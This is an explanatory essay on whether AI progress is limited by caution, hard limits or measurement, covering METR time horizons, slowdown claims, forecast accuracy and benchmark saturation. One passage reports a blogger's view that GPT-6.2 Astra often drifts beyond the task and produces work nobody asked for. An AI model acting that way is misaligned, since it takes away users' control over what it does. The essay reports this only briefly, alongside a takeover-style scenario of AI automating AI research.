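# Is AI held back by caution, by hard limits, or by how its progress is judged?

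## What is the gap between AI capability and AI ambition?

Capability means what an AI model can do with suitable tools, instructions and computing time. Ambition covers what developers plan to do with the model, what users ask of it, and how much effort it spends before it stops. In 2026 the gap between the two was often wide. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's models had sped up the best attack of its kind on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of at least 200. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, though some were newer than the model that worked on the cipher.

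Some people conclude from results like these that the industry promises more than its systems deliver, while others conclude that most users ask for far too little.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained program, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, that turns an input, like a question, into an output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent roughly as a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Agents can also direct other agents. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

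A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. That leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher, which researchers call saturation.

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale of human time. It measures the difficulty of tasks in a large suite by how long people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR estimates the model would succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours, so its 50%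 time horizon was around five hours. This does not mean that the model runs for five hours, or that someone can leave it alone for that long and expect finished work.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do without retraining it, by changing the instructions, the tools, the number of cooperating agents or the computing time. The effect can be large. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% on a set of accounting tasks with a budget of $1 per task, and 56.4% on the same tasks with a budget of $50. Another model, Muse Spark 1.1, already did well on a small budget and barely improved with a larger one, so a modest score does not by itself show that a model was given too few resources.

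### Two gaps under one name

Ambition can exceed capability, and then plans and forecasts fail. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and substantially change what companies produce. El País' *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA* compares that forecast with a study by Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. In the study, agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic failed at many simple jobs when working alone, but did considerably better when working with skilled people.

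A newer version of the complaint is about charts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that forecasts extrapolated from METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research task that an AI can complete, and that the error is growing. OpenAI's figures do show a shortfall, but only relative to a very steep forecast. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

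Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. But Cotra was predicting performance on a suite of software tasks, while Altman was predicting the output of companies, so the first can exceed expectations even if the second falls short.

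The other gap occurs when capability exceeds ambition because people ask or allow AI systems to do too little. Felix Rieseberg, who works on Claude, opens an essay in ponder's *How to be more ambitious* (2026) by admitting that every day brings news of some feat that Rieseberg had not considered, had not thought possible or had lacked the curiosity and time to try. In a small example from One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, which few owners of that keyboard would probably have thought to request. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model studied the keyboard's two control apps, learned from their code how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and produced six playable games at the first attempt.

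Two terms describe different aspects of this second gap. One is capability overhang, the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that people and organisations get from them. For example, an office adds to the overhang if it pays for a leading model and uses it only to tidy e-mails. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) cites as its main evidence that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power", and so seven times as much computing, as the typical user. This shows that use is unequal, but not that the typical user would gain much from seven times the computing, since many requests do not need it. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in people using more.

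Deployment overhang is a narrower term for the difference between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it exercises in use. For example, an agent may be able to fix a program on its own but still wait for a click before every command. Anthropic inferred such an overhang in Claude Code, its coding agent, by timing how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which reflects the most ambitious sessions, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than they were exercising.

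The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because improvements to the product would also lengthen the longest sessions, and the extreme durations fell somewhat after mid-January as the number of users doubled. Subtracting 45 minutes from Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon also wouldn't show how much autonomy goes unused. Anthropic warns that the five hours measure how long a person would need for the task, in an idealised setting with no interruptions or real consequences, while the 45 minutes measure how long the agent ran.

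### Three explanations and what each predicts

The design-caution explanation is that existing models could do much more if instructions, permissions, tools and products were less conservative. If so, changing these while keeping the same model should improve performance a great deal, which anyone with access to a model can test. Fable 5's jump on the accounting tasks fits this prediction, although a $1 cap is more about saving money than caution. Mercor also replaced its standard software for running the models with a version that mirrors parts of a specialised accounting agent, which added only 1.2 percentage points on average. On the same benchmark, then, one change made an enormous difference for at least one model and another made little difference, which is a good reason to distrust general claims about how much "better tools" would help.

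According to the hard-limits explanation, the shortfall comes from the models or the inputs to progress, such as computing power and data. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, listed four possible limits as of September 2025: weak performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. Reliability here means how consistently a system succeeds across repeated runs and small changes, and a good average score can hide inconsistency. The last limit now looks less convincing because, according to Anthropic, by July 2026 models had settled two long-standing open problems in mathematics, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

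If hard limits are the cause, the shortfall should persist despite better instructions, larger budgets and wider permissions, and some of it does. For 58% of Mercor's accounting tasks, no model produced a full solution on any run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that depends heavily on judgment, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

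A hard limit, one that no change of instructions can remove, may still disappear with the next model. Experts disagree about what it would take to remove the rest. UK AISI found some who expect further scaling of today's language models to be enough for general intelligence and others who expect to need a fundamentally new approach. Because a new model may remove hard limits, improvements over time are harder to interpret. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects on which human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, the best agent at first matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8%. Fable 5 was a new model and also had stronger supporting software, so either could explain the rise from 2.5%. Opus 4.8 also had stronger supporting software but reached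 only 8.3%, which suggests that the model accounts for a good part of the rise.

If the measurement explanation is right and the problem lies in the tests, the gap should change size when the test changes and the system does not. One example involves GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor compared five models' scores on the public version with their scores on its own held-out extension. All five scored lower on the extension, by between 13 and 27 points. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five but the highest score on the extension. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone does not easily explain the change in ranking. Some of the public scores probably overstated the models' abilities.

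A benchmark's scoring rule can change the result even when the tasks stay the same. AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week office projects, in which they must work through thousands of e-mails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual marking criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of tasks. The share of criteria met is the more useful figure for someone who can use a nearly right report, while someone who has to sign the report will look at how often the model met every criterion.

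Tests can also hide progress. When METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, models could already complete nearly all the tasks in its suite, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests might not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model twice as good. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

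Caution, hard limits and the way progress is judged can each explain a different part of the same gap. For example, raising the budget from $1 to $50 increased Fable 5's accounting score by 44.6 points but left it 43.6 points short of perfect. A larger budget would probably not have helped further, because the model spent an average of only about $32 per run. Other tools or instructions might recover a few of the missing points. The rest would be due to either a limit of the model or a fault in the marking, and only checking the marking could show which.

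The gap will differ between kinds of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single figure for the gap would hide that difference, and the gap probably has more than one cause.

The causes are also not independent, because people often restrict a system after seeing it fail. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems, has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and often drifts beyond the task. A user who approves each step by hand after seeing that behaviour is cautious because of a limit. Removing the approvals would probably produce more finished work but also more work that nobody asked for, and a fair test of the design-caution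 explanation has to count both.

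## Has AI progress been slow, and compared with what?

Three times between late 2024 and early 2026, people concluded that AI progress was slowing or warned that it might stop. Each time, new models soon continued the measured trend or beat it. Still, some of the claims were right about one way of improving models, or about one product. The same model could also look like a disappointment or a large step, depending on what it was compared with.

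### The slowdown claims and what followed

In late 2024, news outlets reported that people inside leading AI companies were disappointed with their largest training runs. The problem was in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies had long improved their models by making this stage bigger, but the reports suggested that extra computing power now improved them less.

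They were probably right about pretraining. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he still thought it was bringing weaker returns than in the past. But by then companies were also improving models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. They used it to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, managed tasks of 40 minutes. Piper (2025), in *It’s getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, cited the next such model, o3, as evidence against claims that progress had hit a wall, and argued that casual users were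 simply noticing less of the progress.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and became the best-known example of a supposed slowdown. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* recalls a "disappointing launch" with "only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor". Some people took it as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, wasn't close. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to one of them, complained that the only reason given so far was "GPT-5". The reply also considered the most optimistic schedule very unlikely. Jack Clark of Anthropic had just said that things were "pretty well on track" for companies to be able to build a very powerful system by the end of 2026.

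Opinion of AI progress changed within months. Twyman writes in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI as slop in late October 2025 and thought AGI was a decade away, but then tried the new coding agents in December and compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, about twice GPT-5's, but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Anyone who cared mainly about 80% success could fairly have called late 2025 a plateau, though a short one. Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite by then, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

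Around January 2026, people were again talking about AI hitting a wall. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and worried about a financial crash if investors had counted on steady advances. Landymore also quotes him as adding that stalling is "a minority scenario" and continued progress is more likely. Bengio was warning about a risk, so later progress doesn't refute him. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, went further. According to Twyman, he looked at the data early in 2026 and concluded that AI development was in a slump, then reversed that judgment about two months later.

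METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood had gone "from feverish to panicked". The evidence didn't justify panic, because the estimate had a very wide confidence interval. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact.

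### What the trend lines show

A doubling time, the time it takes for the longest measured time horizon to double, is less sensitive to one noisy result. In August 2025 Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He added that the 2025 figure might reflect a one-time jump with o3, followed by a return to the usual pace. The philosopher Dan Williams gives a later figure that draws on METR's update of November 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, time horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024. A change of a few months in the doubling time makes a large difference over a year:

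| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 (Redwood Research) | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 (Redwood Research) | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 (Redwood Research) | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 to November 2026 (Williams) | 3 to 4 months | 8 to 16 times |

The last row overlaps with the two above it and uses a larger set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from METR's revisions.

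The doubling times seem to change little when the analysis changes. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

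Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so a second measure is useful. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models improve so fast that each benchmark can distinguish between them only briefly before it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, so that models from different years can be compared.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the ECI, METR's time horizons and two other indices, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on the ECI, the time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

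The fourth index, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might have gone unnoticed. The measures that did accelerate concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's update of November 2026 shows a similar pattern. Newsroom America reports continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment.

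None of these curves has a good unit for measuring capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may require a huge gain in ability or hardly any. If so, "twice as fast" on an index has no definite meaning. Time horizons are a little better because an hour means something outside the test, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much improvement as going from ten to twenty.

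This matters for a striking estimate from 2026. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, until the end of October, to find out how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is based on AECI, the company's own variant of the ECI. METR's central estimate is that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

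The figure depends heavily on what goes into it:

- Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other choices of analysis.
- With public models alone, one could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The recent unreleased models are what make that reading hard to maintain.
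- Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.
- METR itself warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

An acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For the industry as a whole, the more relevant number is 1.4, which is much less dramatic.

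### GPT-5 by four yardsticks

Compared with the last release, o3, GPT-5 was a modest improvement. METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, against about 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. That increase of about half would imply a doubling time of roughly 200 days, close to the historical average. At 80% success, the increase was smaller, from 20 minutes to 25.

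But OpenAI released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen much of the improvement by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at 4 minutes and GPT-5 at 3 hours, a 45-fold increase in about two and a half years.

Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and predicted that time horizons would double around every 170 days for the next two years. A reader objected that he had put too much weight on one release, since OpenAI might have prioritized a model that was cheap to run over the best one it could build.

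Greenblatt's new forecast soon looked low as well. At 170 days per doubling, a time horizon of 3 hours in August 2025 would have grown to a little over 6 hours by early February 2026, when METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12. The confidence interval started at about 5 hours, so that result alone didn't prove him wrong. According to thezvi, he also expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

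**Human performance.** GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long, but its success varied widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so GPT-5 was already better than an expert at some of these tasks, at least in speed. The experts in METR's comparison also had little context for each task, like a new hire. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time and would be harder to match.

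Spending is difficult to assign to a single model, because companies build data centres to train and run many of them. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion in spending on data centres by 2028. Landymore also cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then under discussion. GPT-5 failed that test, as any 2025 model would have. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thought that changes to search, advertising and software could make the spending worthwhile without AGI. He compared it with the roughly $600 billion that oil and gas companies spend each year.

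Sales are a more direct measure of customers' interest, and they evidently kept growing after GPT-5's release. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. The rise in the growth rate is less impressive than it looks, however. Anthropic had been growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue increases, even if neither company grows any faster.

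### Who forecast progress best?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd himself had predicted that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. That has held so far, but he also assumed too slow a pace when he estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026.

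Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Users could still feel let down when a product came a year late, even if outside experts had expected it even later.

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favours people with views like Todd's. But Williams cites a 2022 tournament that shows the same pattern. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. That score is weak evidence, though, of how much of an ordinary job AI can do.

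*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a much more aggressive yardstick. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and cause runaway progress in 2027. Progress was slower than the scenario at first. It predicted scores of about 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, but the best models scored about 75% when GPT-5 came out. The project later pushed back its expected dates. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

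Whether *AI 2027* is on schedule depends on the forecast. thezvi places the doubling of Anthropic's pace several months earlier than the scenario does, but progress on task length is behind. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index gives 30 to 40 hours, and company data on real research tasks give far shorter times.

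Both comparisons can be right. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. A large speed-up may therefore need less autonomy than *AI 2027* assumed. If so, the scenario's task-length forecasts would be a poor guide to how soon research accelerates, and it would still be unclear whether the acceleration can continue once human researchers become the slowest part. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of an intelligence explosion as saying that METR's report "is missing too much" to support such conclusions.

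### The AI effect

A forecast fixes the standard in advance, but in ordinary argument people often stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine manages it. This is called the AI effect. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter made a version of the line famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI.

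AI researchers had invited some of this scepticism. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* says that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who gave the field its name, told a prospective funder to expect "a significant advance" from ten people working for two months. The book excerpt also argues that the greatest sceptics now spend their time on what "true" thinking is, when the useful questions are what AI can do and how quickly that is changing.

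The standard for judging AI can move fast, as it recently has in mathematics. In 2022 an Olympiad gold medal seemed nearly out of reach for AI. In January 2026 one forecaster set the bar at a paper in a top mathematics journal, and predicted that AI wouldn't manage one that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that as news came in that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, the forecaster decided the prediction had clearly failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous. It also reports that by November a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That was 16 months after the gold medal, and few people would now cite the Olympiad as the test of whether AI can do mathematics.

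People sometimes have good reason to raise the bar for AI, because some old standards were poor proxies for what they cared about. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares measuring intelligence by benchmarks to measuring happiness by the number of times a person smiles per day. It argues that a bad measure is worse than a vague concept, and that the trend one finds depends on which tasks one selects. There is good evidence for part of this. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

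The same essay also argues that no score, not even 100%, would show that a system is AGI. That may be true of any single test, but if sceptics reject one test after another and never name a result that would change their minds, no amount of progress can count as evidence against their view. METR's newer tasks are a better response, because they test judgment directly and models currently fail some of them. Another honest option is to concede the point about capability and dispute the economic effects. Hanania does this in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, granting that people who predicted rapid improvement "have clearly been correct" and asking where the growth and the job losses are.

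Williams tries to say what a sceptic can still responsibly claim. Many people who work on AI safety believe that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Williams sympathises with those who doubt this, since extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. A sceptic can reasonably expect the feedback loop from automated research to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual. But a responsible sceptic can't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Williams also knows of no decisive argument against the more dramatic view, and thinks the chance that it is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

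Williams concludes that the strongest sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. That is a sensible rule, but sceptics lose little by conceding the direction, because steady improvement is compatible with AGI in 2028 or in 2060. Most disputes since 2024 have been about speed, and on that question the doubling times are much stronger evidence than the reception of any one model.

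## What does it mean when a benchmark score stops rising?

A benchmark score can level off because models have stopped improving or because the test has little left to measure, and the two look the same on a chart. Lee reports, for example, that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge from history to astronomy, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The score rose by less than four points after GPT-4, but over roughly the same period the length of software task that the best models could complete grew from minutes to hours.

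### Why equal improvements add fewer points

Statisticians often model test scores with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A model that starts at 50% therefore rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98% as it gains four units. The first unit adds 23 points and the last adds 3, although the last still removes about 60% of the remaining errors.

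Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Lee estimates that a model that answers correctly can score at most about 93%. The table shows the same six equally spaced levels of ability under three ways of scoring. The third column assumes that models never match a wrong answer in the key.

| Level of ability | Perfect answer key | 6.5% of questions faulty | Ten steps, all of which must be right |
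|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 25% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 28% |
| 5 | 95% | 89% | 62% |
| 6 | 98% | 92% | 83% |

On MMLU, GPT-4o gained 2.3 points over GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 gained only 1.5 more. The apparent slowdown disappears after the correction, because with a ceiling of 93.5%, each gain is about 0.4 of a unit on the logistic scale. But differences this close to the ceiling could also be random noise, so we can't tell from these scores whether progress slowed or stayed steady.

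The logistic curve is a convention, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. With a different curve, the equal steps would fall in different places. But whichever curve is used, scores on any test with a maximum have to flatten somewhere below that maximum.

The last column of the table has a different problem. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake means failure, the score stays near zero while the model gets much better at each step, then rises sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University used this point to dispute claims that large language models acquire some abilities suddenly. For several of those abilities, the jump disappeared when they gave the same outputs partial credit. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole task done, but it is a poor guide to how fast the model was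 improving beforehand.

METR's test of whether models can design useful AI evaluations may be a similar case. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a count of useful designs would show no progress. But Newsroom America reports that grades rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

### How common is saturation?

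Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. They call it stagnation if the best models are indistinguishable but score far below that level. Reaching human performance doesn't count as saturation, because a test can still distinguish between models that all do better than people.

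To measure saturation, the study divides the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The index was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 in all, can fairly be called saturated in the sense that it is hard to rank the best models by their scores, but the models haven't necessarily mastered them. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score about 30% can get a high value.

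The share also depends on how one calculates the uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 94%, their formula gives an index of 0.91, or very high saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, the gap is about three times its standard error and the index is almost zero. When they applied the full number to their own data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking of benchmarks changed little, so comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the headline share.

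Those comparisons are useful for anyone designing a test:

- Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two. The trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age had one of the most consistent effects once the analysis included other features.
- Larger test sets were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, since more questions mean less uncertainty, but it is also a real advantage if the aim is to tell similar models apart.
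- Benchmarks that experts had put together lasted better than others of similar age.
- Open-ended answers made no clear difference. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

### METR's task suite near its limit

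METR's time horizons behave differently when the tasks run out. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR has since explained in detail how it fits the numbers. Each model attempts each of about 230 tasks several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its predicted success rate is 50%. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

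METR calculates the confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. This works well if a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others. But Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at some of the hardest tasks, and no task in the suite takes a person much more than 30 hours. If a sample leaves out a few of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to limit the estimate, which is why the interval ran from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

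More long tasks narrow the interval. METR had already expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. This is probably a minor problem, since ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, and the choice of tasks matters more.

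The larger suite soon reached its limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's estimates kept rising after its task suite saturated, but their error bars grew. The errors also skewed high, because most of the reasonable changes METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. In March 2026 it removed a term that had made the fitted curves too shallow, which cut recent estimates by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. METR also likely overestimated the length of many of the longest tasks. Correcting for that might lower the estimates by another 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

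In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Lewis suggests that the suite really combines two tests, one of very short tasks that separate models weakly and one of longer tasks that separate them sharply. A long task is a chain of short ones, so a small gain on each step becomes a large gain on the whole task, as in the last column of the table above.

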